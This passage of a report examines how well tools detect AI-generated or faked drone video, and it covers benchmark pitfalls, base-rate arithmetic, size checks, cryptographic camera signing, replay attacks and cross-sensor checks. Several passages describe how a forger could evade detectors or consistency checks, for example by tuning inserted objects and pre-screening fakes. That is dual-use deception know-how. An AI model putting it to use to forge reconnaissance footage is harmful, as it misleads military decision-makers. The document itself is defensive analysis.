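Tan and colleagues tested their own trained model, also called VideoVeritas, on several existing collections and on MintVid, a new set of about 3,000 fakes from nine recent generators plus some 200 real and fake clips that anyone could check against known facts. VideoVeritas averaged 89% accuracy across the tests, against 78% for the runner-up, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview. It was less accurate on some generators, scoring 68% on clips from OpenAI's Sora 2 and 56% on clips from one talking-face generator. It scored 96% on the clips that contradicted known facts, where several untrained models also reached about 90%. Detecting such contradictions would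 be of little use in reconnaissance, because a fake truck on a real road doesn't contradict any known fact.

These scores probably overstate how well the tools work, because fake and real clips in a benchmark often differ in ways unrelated to generation. Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, using a program that does not analyse the picture. Video compression stores some frames whole and others as changes from their neighbours. Counting each type of frame was enough to separate real from generated clips in GenVidBench, a widely used benchmark, with an AUC of 0.999. The real clips were longer than the fakes and had a different frame rate. A tool trained on such clips could score well by recognising which collection a file came from.

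Ma and colleagues converted all their videos to the same compression format, which removes some of these clues. However, Cakiroglu and colleagues could still use frame counts to distinguish real from generated videos in their sample of AIGVDBench.

Detection tools scored much lower in a test on more relevant subjects. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, collected 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other crises, and had nine generators continue each clip from its first frame. Seven conventional tools had AUCs of 0.68 to 0.99 on earlier benchmarks. Here, their average AUC ranged from 0.44 to 0.57 depending on the generator. With thresholds set to flag 5% of the genuine clips, they caught on average only 3% to 8% of the fakes, about as many as random flagging at the same rate would.

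Starting from a real picture seems to make generated video harder to detect, at least for vision-language models trained to spot fakes. In a comparison using one generator, the trained models caught 71% of clips made from text alone, 43% of those made from a real first frame, and 28% of those made from real first and last frames. Object insertion, which the makers of the flag-raising videos used, keeps even more real footage, since almost every pixel in every frame is real.

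### After the clip has been reposted

Clips on social media have usually been compressed several times. *Reality Perception Gap* measures how this affects detection tools. Liu and colleagues assembled 10,000 videos, about 70% of them fake. More than half the source footage came from searching YouTube for crime, disaster, surveillance and war, and the rest came from general collections. Three generators made new clips from real first frames, and other software altered real footage by replacing a person, changing the lighting or extending the clip.

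Every video then went through simulated reposting, which compressed it with settings copied from platforms such as WhatsApp, TikTok and X. Four in ten went through one round, and the rest went through 5, 10 or 20. The team also stripped the files' metadata and matched the lengths of real and fake clips, so that a tool couldn't use either to tell them apart.

The team tested 18 tools with their developers' settings. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the best of them, WaveRep, caught 14% of the fakes. The table shows five of the tools, first at the threshold their developers chose and then at the stricter one.

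| Tool | Evidence it uses | AUC | Fakes caught at own threshold | Genuine clips flagged at own threshold | Fakes caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveRep | fine detail | 0.64 | 12% | 0.5% | 14% |
| Skyra-RL | vision-language model | 0.60 | 28% | 2.5% | 11% |
| VideoVeritas | vision-language model | 0.56 | 27% | 18% | 3% |
| D3 | change between frames | 0.69 | 74% | 44% | 1.3% |
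| FIRE | reconstruction errors | 0.55 | 100% | 100% | 1.2% |

D3 has the highest AUC of all 18 tools, yet at a 1% false-alarm rate it is hardly better than chance. It ranks fakes slightly above genuine clips on average, but its highest scores go to about as many genuine clips as fakes. AUC is therefore a poor guide to whether a tool is usable when false alarms must be rare. FIRE detected every fake, but only because it flagged every clip, including the genuine ones.

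The tools failed for more than one reason. WaveRep's AUC was 0.98 on AIGVDBench and 0.93 on the new videos, then fell to about 0.5 within five rounds of compression, which discards the fine detail WaveRep relies on. Skyra-RL's AUC dropped from 0.74 on AIGVDBench to 0.63 on the new videos before any compression, so the new generators and subjects were enough to lower its score. D3 stayed near 0.69 throughout.

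The fakes in this test were harder to catch than some others would be, because WaveRep's traces survive one round of compression better than many. *Learning Reconstruction Errors as Spatiotemporal Evidence for AI-Generated Video Detection* (2026) reports that its tool kept an average AUC above 0.92 on one test set even after fairly strong compression, and that the AUC hardly changed on another. The developers tested it themselves, and the AUC can't be used to work out how many fakes the tool would catch at a 1% false-alarm rate. Still, the result is a reason not to treat 15% as a permanent limit. It also suggests that an army checking video that comes straight from its own drones and may have been compressed only once could do better than one checking clips from Telegram.

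Liang and colleagues found an even steeper drop in their own simulation of reposting. Trained vision-language models caught 46% of the fakes before reposting and 1.4% afterwards.

### One hundred fakes among ten thousand clips

If an intelligence staff receives 10,000 clips, of which 100 are generated, and runs a tool that catches 15% of fakes at a 1% false-alarm rate, the tool flags 15 of the fakes and 99 of the 9,900 genuine clips. This performance is slightly better than WaveRep's on the reposted videos.

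| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Generated clips (100) | 15 | 85 |
| Genuine clips (9,900) | 99 | 9,801 |
| Chance that a clip in this column is generated | 13% | 0.86% |

When a detector flags a clip, the chance that the clip is generated rises from 1% to 13%, so about seven in eight flagged clips are genuine. A clean result lowers the chance only from 1% to 0.86%. An analyst who sees "no sign of AI generation" beside a clip has therefore learned almost nothing about whether it is genuine, although the phrase sounds like approval.

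The staff would still have to sort the 114 flagged clips, and people are not very good at this. Liu and colleagues asked 212 students and 13 AI specialists to judge 22 of their clips. The students were right 55% of the time and the specialists 52%.

How much a flag means depends on where the clip came from. If half the clips on a Telegram channel are generated, a flag from the same tool raises the chance that a clip is synthetic from 50% to 94%, which would justify ignoring it. A clean result lowers the chance only to 46%, so it is weak evidence that the clip is real.

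Better tools would first make clean results more reliable. On two standard benchmarks, with thresholds set to flag about 5% of genuine clips, Cakiroglu and colleagues found that a version of WaveRep caught 93% of the fakes on average, though WaveRep's developers had trained it on clips from some of the same generators. At those rates, it would catch 93 fakes among the 10,000 clips and flag 495 genuine ones. A flagged clip would have a 16% chance of being fake, only slightly higher than before, but a clip that passed would have less than a 0.1% chance, down from 1% before testing. Staff could then safely skip most of the footage and concentrate on the flagged clips.

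A low false-alarm rate can still produce many false alarms at military scale. Ukraine's software processes about 100,000 drone video streams a month. A forensic tool with a 1% false-alarm rate that checked them all would wrongly flag about 1,000 a month, even if Russia sent no fakes.

### Drone footage

There appears to be no public test of these tools on generated reconnaissance video, whether ordinary or thermal. Liu and colleagues' war and surveillance clips may include drone footage, but the team doesn't report aerial or thermal footage separately.

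The most closely related tests use still images taken from above. *GDD* (Arndt, Dias and colleagues, 2026), a project at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, collected 8,500 real aerial and satellite images and 9,910 fakes. Some of the fakes are wholly generated, and others are real images with pasted objects or a generated patch. The team tested five tools for spotting fakes and two for locating the altered area, and found that tools trained on earlier, much larger collections had learned the quirks of those collections and did poorly on other images.

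This casts doubt on results based on those earlier datasets. *Deepfake Geography* (2025), for instance, trained its tools on about 134,000 satellite images from two collections that Arndt and colleagues criticise for visible flaws or for relying on a single type of generator. It also notes that research on fake faces doesn't carry over, because satellite images contain no blinking eyes or skin. Suitable data is even scarcer for locally edited images. *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset* (2026) describes a prototype of only 60 pictures, half of them altered. None of this work covers motion, so it can't show whether comparing frames would expose a fake truck.

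Footage from drones is likely to raise the false-alarm rate. Cakiroglu and colleagues set each tool to flag 5% of the genuine clips in its own benchmark, then ran it on genuine clips from other collections. Every tool flagged at least 15% of the clips in at least one other collection, and one tool flagged every clip in a collection that ran at 3 frames per second.

One of the tools, ReStraV, was particularly sensitive to repeated frames, which appear when software raises a video's frame rate. A weak drone link that freezes the picture also repeats frames, so ReStraV might mistake genuine drone footage for a fake. Camera faults can also cause false alarms. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, D3's false-alarm rate rose by 39 percentage points on genuine clips with grain, skewed motion, colour fringes or a lens that kept refocusing.

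An army could reduce these errors by setting the threshold on its own genuine footage, of which it has plenty. Cakiroglu and colleagues found that this brought the false-alarm rate back to about 5%, but on unfamiliar collections it also cut the share of fakes that ReStraV caught from 39% to 22%.

Small targets add another difficulty. Suppose a forger inserts the truck from the earlier example, 16 pixels by 5, into a genuine frame of 1,280 by 720. The truck covers 80 of about 920,000 pixels, so less than 0.01% of the picture is fake.

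Ma and colleagues prepared the videos in their benchmark by cropping each frame to its central square and shrinking that to 256 by 256 pixels. This would leave the truck less than 6 pixels long and 2 wide, or remove it altogether if it were near the left or right edge of the frame. A tool that examined the full frame in small tiles would avoid both problems, but it would make many more decisions per clip and so have many more chances to raise a false alarm.

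Liu and colleagues' clips with a replaced person are the closest available comparison. WaveRep and two other tools detected these clips more easily than the other fakes, probably because the traces of generation were concentrated in the new person. D3 did slightly worse on them than on the other fakes, and Skyra-RL and two others performed at or below chance, because the background and camera movement were real. But the person was the main subject of those clips and took up far more of the frame than a truck would in surveillance drone footage.

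Heavy compression makes it even harder to tell whether a small object is real or generated. The common H.264 format works in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, so a whole truck could fit inside one block. If the video link has little capacity, the block may keep only a dark smear that looks much the same for a real truck as for a generated one.

Generated thermal video is probably the hardest to recognise, though this is an inference. Developers built these detection tools mainly using colour video from the web, and the tools' thresholds already fail on colour video from a different website. Thermal images have no colour, and their grain comes from a different kind of sensor. A vision-language model might also struggle to judge whether a truck's engine is too bright for a vehicle that has been parked for an hour. Testing whether thermal video is harder would require a large collection of genuine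 and generated thermal clips.

### A soldier three metres wide

Geometry offers a check that doesn't depend on traces or training. The sensor of a digital camera is a grid of tiny squares, one for each pixel, and the width of a square is the pixel pitch. The ground that one pixel covers, as seen from straight above, is

*ground size per pixel* = *altitude* × *pixel pitch* / *focal length*

The formula follows from similar triangles. Rays from opposite edges of a pixel cross in the lens and spread out towards the ground, so the ratio of the pixel's width to the focal length equals the ratio of the width of ground it covers to the altitude. With a pixel pitch of 4 micrometres and a focal length of 40 millimetres, that ratio is 1 to 10,000. At an altitude of 500 metres, each pixel covers 5 centimetres, so a figure 60 pixels wide would be 3 metres wide. A real soldier, about half a metre across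 the shoulders, should take up about 10 pixels.

The calculation is only as good as the numbers in it. Four mistakes are easy to make:

- If the camera looks down at an angle of 45 degrees, the ground in the middle of the picture is about 707 metres away, not 500. Each pixel covers about 7 centimetres across the view, and the figure is 4.2 metres wide.
- A drone may report its height above the point where it took off. If the village lies 100 metres higher than that, the true altitude is 400 metres, and the figure shrinks to 2.4 metres.
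- Somebody may have enlarged the video to twice its original width. Each pixel then covers 2.5 centimetres, and the figure is 1.5 metres wide, which could be a man with his arms out.
- If somebody halved the video's width instead, each pixel covers 10 centimetres and the figure is 6 metres wide.

Analysts can avoid most of these problems by measuring something else in the same frame for scale. If a house is 200 pixels long in the video and 10 metres long on a satellite image, each pixel near it covers 5 centimetres. One researcher used a satellite image to measure the oversized soldier in the Bilyi Kolodiaz clip. This method needs no data from the drone or its camera, so it suits clips from social media.

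The check works best on objects that appear large in the frame. An error of one pixel at each edge changes the measured width of the 60-pixel soldier by about 3%. At half a metre per pixel, a truck is only 5 pixels wide, and the same error could give a width anywhere from 1.5 to 3.5 metres. That range covers everything from a car to a tank, so the check can't expose a false truck of roughly the right size in distant reconnaissance footage.

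A forger who knows about the size check can pass it by drawing the soldier at the right width, such as 10 pixels from a drone at 500 metres. The forger also has to keep the size right as the drone moves. If it climbs to 600 metres, the soldier should shrink to about 8 pixels, and the house beside him should shrink in proportion. A careful forger could also correct the walking speed and the direction of the shadow, and discard any clip that a publicly available forensic tool flags. If every fake that reached the staff had already passed that tool, a clean result from it would be no evidence that a video was real.

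Liu and colleagues acknowledge that no tool could detect generated video from its content if it matched real video both in its fine detail and in what it shows. They suggest that generators embed a signature in everything they produce, but an army making false footage would have no reason to use such a generator. Signing footage in the camera proves where a genuine clip came from and doesn't depend on the forger's cooperation.

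The size check reveals more when the person checking knows the camera better than the forger does. The forger of a Telegram clip chose the drone, knows its height and lens, and can make an inserted figure the right size. Someone who replaces an enemy drone's feed has to work out the camera's height, lens and angle, all of which the drone's owner knows. A 20% mistake in the height would make every inserted soldier about 20% too large or too small, and the owner could measure the error against the nearest house.

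## Authenticating a feed and checking it against other sensors

The owner of a drone can also give its camera a secret key. If the camera signs its footage with that key, the receiver can check whether each frame came from that camera and whether it has been changed since. Better video generators make traces of generation harder to find, but they don't weaken this check, because it doesn't depend on what the picture shows.

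### Signing a clip

ONVIF's *Media Signing Specification* (2026) gives a detailed public description of the process. ONVIF sets industry standards for security cameras, but its method could work much the same way on a digital drone camera, such as the one that filmed the truck on the forest road.

The camera first calculates a hash of each compressed frame. A hash is a short number of fixed length computed from the data, and even a tiny change to the frame produces a completely different hash. Compressed video comes in groups, each beginning with a frame that is stored whole. The camera ties each later frame to the whole frame that started its group by hashing their two hashes together:

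*linked hash* = H(*hash of the whole frame*, *hash of the later frame*)

where H is the hash function. Moving a genuine frame from one group to another therefore breaks the link.

At the end of each group of frames, the camera lists the linked hashes and adds the start and end times and a running number. It also adds the hash of the whole frame that began the previous group, which fixes the order of the groups.

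On a drone, this package should also include the position and lens direction, because genuine footage of a truck becomes false targeting data if somebody changes the coordinates attached to it. ONVIF has no standard field for position. Its June 2026 text describes a way to sign extra data, but according to the revision history, ONVIF has removed the field for that data.

The camera then hashes the package and sends the hash to secure hardware, which signs it with the private key stored there. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature fits the package, but producing a valid signature for a different package requires the private key. The camera inserts the package and signature into the video stream in a type of data unit that ordinary players ignore.

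The software at the ground station checks the key before the video. The stream carries the public key and a certificate, a signed statement that the key belongs to a particular camera. The software verifies the certificate using the manufacturer's root certificate, which it must have obtained separately, because otherwise a forger could invent both the camera and the manufacturer. It then verifies the signature, hashes the frames it received and compares the hashes with the list. ONVIF defines four possible outcomes: authentic, authentic with parts missing, not signed, and not authentic.

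### Gaps, replays and delay

Radio links often lose frames, and the list of hashes lets the software check the ones that arrive. If 23 frames of a 25-frame group arrive intact, the software can confirm those 23 and report that two are missing. A camera can leave out the list to save bandwidth, but then a single lost frame makes the check fail for the whole group. At 25 frames per second and 32 bytes per hash, the list takes up 800 bytes per second, or 0.64% of a one-megabit-per-second link.

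An adversary who can delete selected frames could remove the footage of a truck crossing a clearing. The receiver would detect the gap but could not recover what the missing frames showed, so it should treat that period as unobserved. The last seconds of a clip may also be unsigned, because the camera signs each group of frames only after the group ends.

A replay is old footage that someone sends again. Yesterday's recording of an empty road still has valid signatures and would pass the checks ONVIF lists, which are meant to establish whether a recording is genuine, for example in court. For a live feed, the receiver must also compare the signed times with its own clock and reject any running number it has already received.

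Esquivel Morel, Murry and colleagues, in *Enhancing Drone Video Analytics Security Management using an AERPAW Testbed*, tested a similar rule on a US research testbed for drones and wireless networks. Their software accepted a frame only if its number was higher than all previous numbers, which filtered out the copies when a simulated attacker sent every packet twice. They also injected three false frames, each with an empty signature, for every real one. This tested whether the software checked signatures, not whether an attacker could forge one.

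Signing whole groups also delays verification. If each group lasts a second, a false frame can stay on screen for a second or more before the software rejects it. ONVIF recommends splitting groups that last longer than five seconds. The delay hardly matters for an archive or a detector that can wait, but it could be too long for a pilot in the final moments of an attack.

Esquivel Morel and colleagues instead checked a signature on every packet, so the receiver could drop false packets immediately. With ECDSA, a common signature method, the drone sent 19% fewer frames per second. The missions took only 0.9% to 2.3% longer, because the drone spent most of its time flying and transmitted video at a few points. But a front-line pilot steers by the video throughout the flight, so the lower frame rate would probably matter much more than the longer mission.

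### Standards in 2026

ONVIF first published its media signing specification in December 2024. According to ONVIF's *Media Signing Add-on*, the version against which manufacturers will certify their products was still a release candidate in August 2026, and ONVIF expected to finish it at the end of the year. It covers live video in the H.264 and H.265 compression formats. Axis, a camera manufacturer, already offers its own version of media signing, described in *Signed Video*.

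The other main standard is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). It attaches to each file a signed record of its origin and edits, and is mainly for publishers. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) reports that 54 products from 31 companies had passed its conformance tests by 14 May 2026. The US Defense Department displays these credentials on its public media site, which is used for publicity rather than reconnaissance.

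C2PA's guidance also warns that taking a screenshot or re-exporting a file can strip its credentials, so a Telegram clip without them is no more suspicious than most others there. In a military network where every camera signs its footage, a missing signature would be a reason to reject the video. If the software accepted unsigned video as a fallback, a forger could bypass the check by leaving out the signature.

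Version 2.3 of the C2PA standard, published in early 2026, added support for live video. Unified Streaming's *When a Man-in-the-Middle tries crashing the live streaming party* (2026) reports that the company's prototype used 0.56% extra bandwidth, compared with about 5% for an earlier approach. But IBC's description of a broadcasting conference talk, *Open Source C2PA live-streaming ingestion with WebRTC using Digitally Signed Content* (2026), notes that live signing doesn't yet support MPEG transport streams, the packaging that American military video standards have traditionally used. The speakers proposed avoiding this problem by putting the signatures directly into the compressed video.

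The main contribution of STANAG 4609, the NATO standard for military video, is a detailed record that accompanies the pictures. *STANAG 4609 ISR video* (2025), by the software vendor ImpleoTV, describes dozens of fields per frame, including the sensor's position and orientation, the aircraft's heading and speed, and the camera's field of view. None of these fields proves where the footage came from. In the United States, a new board is now responsible for these standards. Its public charter, in NGA's *GEOINT Media Standards Board (GMSB)*, covers compatibility and quality but doesn't mention signing, although the detailed standards or classified rules may.

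No public report appears to describe a tactical drone that signs its video at the camera. Many front-line FPV drones send analogue video, which neither standard covers. On small digital drones, signing would have to fit within the weight and power limits that Sharifi and colleagues describe. Some military links probably use encryption that also rejects altered data, but that protection ends at the ground station. A signature made at the camera could stay with the video through to the detector and the archive, and expose an intruder who changed only the detector's copy.

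That works only if nothing recompresses the video in transit, because compression changes the frames and therefore their hashes. A platform that converts incoming video would have to check the camera's signature first and then sign the converted copy itself. Anyone who broke into the platform's signing server could sign false footage.

### What a valid signature leaves open

A valid signature doesn't prove that the scene was real. The table shows what a receiver using ONVIF's checks would conclude in several situations.

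| What happened | Result of the check |
|---|---|
| Someone altered a frame on the way | Not authentic |
| Someone deleted frames | Authentic, with parts missing |
| Someone removed all the signatures | Not signed |
| Someone replayed yesterday's footage | Authentic, unless the receiver also checks the time |
| The camera filmed a wooden launcher | Authentic |
| The camera filmed a projected image | Authentic |
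| An enemy used a captured camera | Authentic, unless the owner has cancelled its key |

The abstract patterns in the Phantom Path experiment would have carried valid signatures, because the camera did film them. A fault inside the camera can also put a valid signature on a deceptive image. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Adam Horshack got a Nikon camera to sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. The signed picture was an exact digital copy, not a photograph of a screen. The cryptography worked, but a flaw in one of the camera's functions let it sign something it had never photographed.

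Nikon suspended its signing service and said it would cancel every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. The suspension alone only stopped new users from installing certificates, according to PetaPixel. Cancelling a certificate works only if notice of the cancellation reaches the receiver, and a ground station that has been offline for a week may still accept the old key.

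Armies would face this problem constantly, because small drones often come down on enemy ground with their keys on board. Secure hardware makes it hard to extract a key, but someone who gets the drone working again could still use its camera to record signed video. The unit would need to cancel the key as soon as it lost the drone and reject anything signed after the loss.

Esquivel Morel and colleagues proposed a partial safeguard, an alarm that goes off when a drone strays too far from the straight line between two planned points. They tested it by changing the flight software to imitate a capture. The alarm might reveal that someone had hijacked a drone in flight, but it would be little help with an FPV drone, whose pilot follows no fixed route.

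### Whether the picture moves as the aircraft does

A drone records its own movement, so software can compare that record with the movement visible in the video. The best-known test of this idea did the reverse, using video to detect false satellite positions. *VISAS*, a 2022 workshop paper by Davidovich, Nassi and Elovici at the NDSS security conference, relies on the fact that each new frame resembles the first one less as the drone flies farther away. The software saves one frame per second, measures its similarity to the first, and fits a line relating similarity to the distance reported by the satellite receiver. It predicts the distance for the next frame and raises an alarm if the receiver's reading doesn't match.

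In their simulation of a drone 100 metres above Manhattan, the line was approximately

*similarity* = 93.2 − 0.464 × *distance in metres*

If the similarity has fallen to 70, the drone should have travelled about 50 metres. A receiver that reports 20 metres is probably wrong.

Davidovich and colleagues also flew a commercial drone over two urban areas at 50 and 100 metres. They claim the method detects any false position between 1 and 4 metres from the true one. But they report no flight with a false satellite signal, and derived the claim from how well the method predicted distances on genuine flights. The largest prediction errors on those flights were 6 metres at the lower altitude and 5 at the higher, so an alarm set at 2.5 metres would sometimes have gone off when the signal was genuine. The drone also flew at only 4 kilometres per hour, about walking pace.

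The method needs a varied landscape. Over a simulated lake, the average error of the fitted line was more than 15 times larger than over Manhattan. The error also rose sharply when the team darkened the images to 10% of their original brightness. Snow-covered fields might cause similar trouble, though the team didn't test them.

Davidovich and colleagues assume that nobody can fake the video. An army worried about feed substitution would instead have to trust the navigation data more than the video. The calculation works either way, but a mismatch doesn't show which source is false. Near the front, jamming may often disturb the satellite signal, so a mismatch would usually have nothing to do with the video. Gyroscopes and accelerometers are a better comparison because they don't depend on a radio signal, although their errors build up over time.

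Comparing movement can expose a replaced scene but not an inserted truck, because the real background still moves correctly. Matching frames against satellite pictures, another method the paper reviews, has the same weakness and also requires pictures of the whole area in advance.

### Turning the camera without warning

A ground station could test whether a feed is live by commanding a small turn at an unpredictable moment and measuring whether the picture shifts by the expected amount. If the camera's view is 40 degrees wide and 1,280 pixels across, each degree covers about 32 pixels, so a 3-degree turn should move the middle of the picture by about 96 pixels.

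A recording can't respond to a command given after it was made. If the software picks each turn at random from eight directions, a recording that happens to contain a turn will match the command about one time in eight, and one that contains three turns will match all three commands about one time in 500. The software could run this test while the drone is searching, when a slight turn would do no harm.

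This is a proposal, and there appears to be no published trial of it on drone video. It would not detect an inserted truck or a wooden launcher. A generated feed could also pass if its maker could read the command and render the new view quickly enough. Encrypting the commands would make them harder to read, and a tight limit on the response time would leave less time for rendering.

### When the other sensors are false too

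Cross-checks can fail if an intruder controls the data on both sides of the comparison. Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2023) showed this in simulation in *Stealthy Perception-based Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*. Their virtual drone used its camera to follow a moving vehicle and land on it. A standard statistical test and a neural network checked for inconsistencies, each set to raise a false alarm in 1% of checks during normal flight.

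When Khazraei and colleagues falsified only the images, the alarms mostly worked, because the position implied by the false images didn't match the other sensors' data. In one of the two tasks, once the drone was 0.4 metres from its intended position, the statistical test raised an alarm in 79% of checks and the neural network in 42%. At 0.6 metres, both raised an alarm in every check.

When the team falsified the images and the other sensor readings so that they agreed, both programs raised alarms in about 1% of checks, the same rate as in normal flight. Meanwhile, the drone drifted up to 3 metres away from the vehicle it was following. In the landing task it ended up about 1 metre off, at which point the vehicle left the camera's view.

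The intruder in this simulation could read and replace the drone's camera images and sensor readings during flight, and had an accurate model of how the drone moved. The false images showed a marked vehicle in a slightly wrong place against a familiar background, and the team made them with ordinary image editing, not a generative model. Nobody has publicly shown this level of control over a military drone, but the result shows that comparing more data does not guarantee that software will notice a false picture.

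At a 1% false-alarm rate, software that checks once a second will raise about 36 false alarms in an hour of normal flight. A practical system would have to wait for several alarms in a short period before responding, so a brief falsification could succeed before the system reacted.

Comparing the video with other sensor readings is safest on board the drone, where the computer receives the data directly from the sensors and an intruder on the radio link can't reach it. The drone would then sign the result and send it down with the video. Comparing them on the ground protects much less, because the video and the readings have usually arrived over the same link.

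### A second drone over the same road

A second drone with its own link and its own key is a stronger check, because an intruder would have to falsify both feeds in matching ways. If an intruder has a 5% chance of controlling each link, and the two links are independent, the chance of controlling both is 0.25%. If both drones send their video through the same server, the second adds little protection against a break-in there, because the intruder could falsify both feeds.

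The second view also helps to identify the kind of deception. A truck inserted into the first feed will be missing from the second. The two drones have to look at almost the same time, because a real truck travelling at 36 kilometres per hour covers 600 metres in a minute and may have driven away.

Two viewpoints can also reveal whether an object has height. If one drone is directly above a truck and another is 500 metres to the side, both at an altitude of 500 metres, the roof of a 3-metre-high truck appears about 3 metres further along the ground in the second view. The outline of an aircraft painted on concrete doesn't shift. A wooden launcher with the right height passes this test, so the unit would need a thermal camera or a closer look to identify it as a decoy. If the first drone already carries a thermal camera, that camera adds a different kind of evidence, but its video travels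 over the same link.

A unit can lose real targets while waiting for a second flight, so it could send one only when footage has no valid signature or has failed the motion check.

### Trials with unfamiliar decoys

An army can test its detector against deception before an enemy tries any. The trial could use the real, generated and empty clips from the test proposed earlier, plus clips of physical decoys. Testers should report recall on the real vehicles, the false-alarm rate on the empty clips, and the shares of decoys and of generated vehicles that the detector accepts as real. A single accuracy figure can hide a high rate of false reports. The reconnaissance unit's detector in the earlier example missed 20 real targets, reported targets in about 20 empty clips and accepted 60 decoys. It made about 100 errors in 10,000 clips, so it was 99% accurate even though half of its reports were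 wrong.

The trial must use kinds of decoys that the developers didn't use in training, or it will measure memorization of the training data. Holding back some frames isn't enough, because neighbouring frames of a clip are nearly identical. If the developers trained on dummy tanks and launchers, the testers could use dummy radars from another workshop, at a site that the training footage doesn't show. The generated clips should come from generators that the developers haven't used, and should match the real clips in length, frame rate and compression.

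Small trials leave a lot of uncertainty. If a detector accepts 30 of 50 decoys, the measured rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 46% to 74%. If it accepts none of the 50, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. These ranges assume 50 separate decoys, because 50 clips of the same wooden launcher provide little more information than a few. Measuring the false-alarm rate takes far more clips because false alarms are rare. At a rate of 0.2%, 1,000 empty clips would produce about two false alarms, too few to tell a detector from one with twice the false-alarm rate.

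The real vehicles should include damaged, muddy and oddly painted ones, to show whether retraining on dummies has lowered recall. In the earlier example, retraining cut the share of decoys accepted from 60% to 10%. If it also lowered recall from 80% to 65%, precision would reach about 68% instead of 73%, and the unit would find 15 fewer real targets.

A detector's scores also don't show how staff will act on its reports. In some runs, the testers could send the results to a duty officer who doesn't know which targets are false, and record how many the officer approves and how long each decision takes. They could also replay old footage into the unit's test network, or remove the signatures, and see whether anyone notices. The testers need new decoys after each retraining, because developers will probably have added the old ones to the training data.
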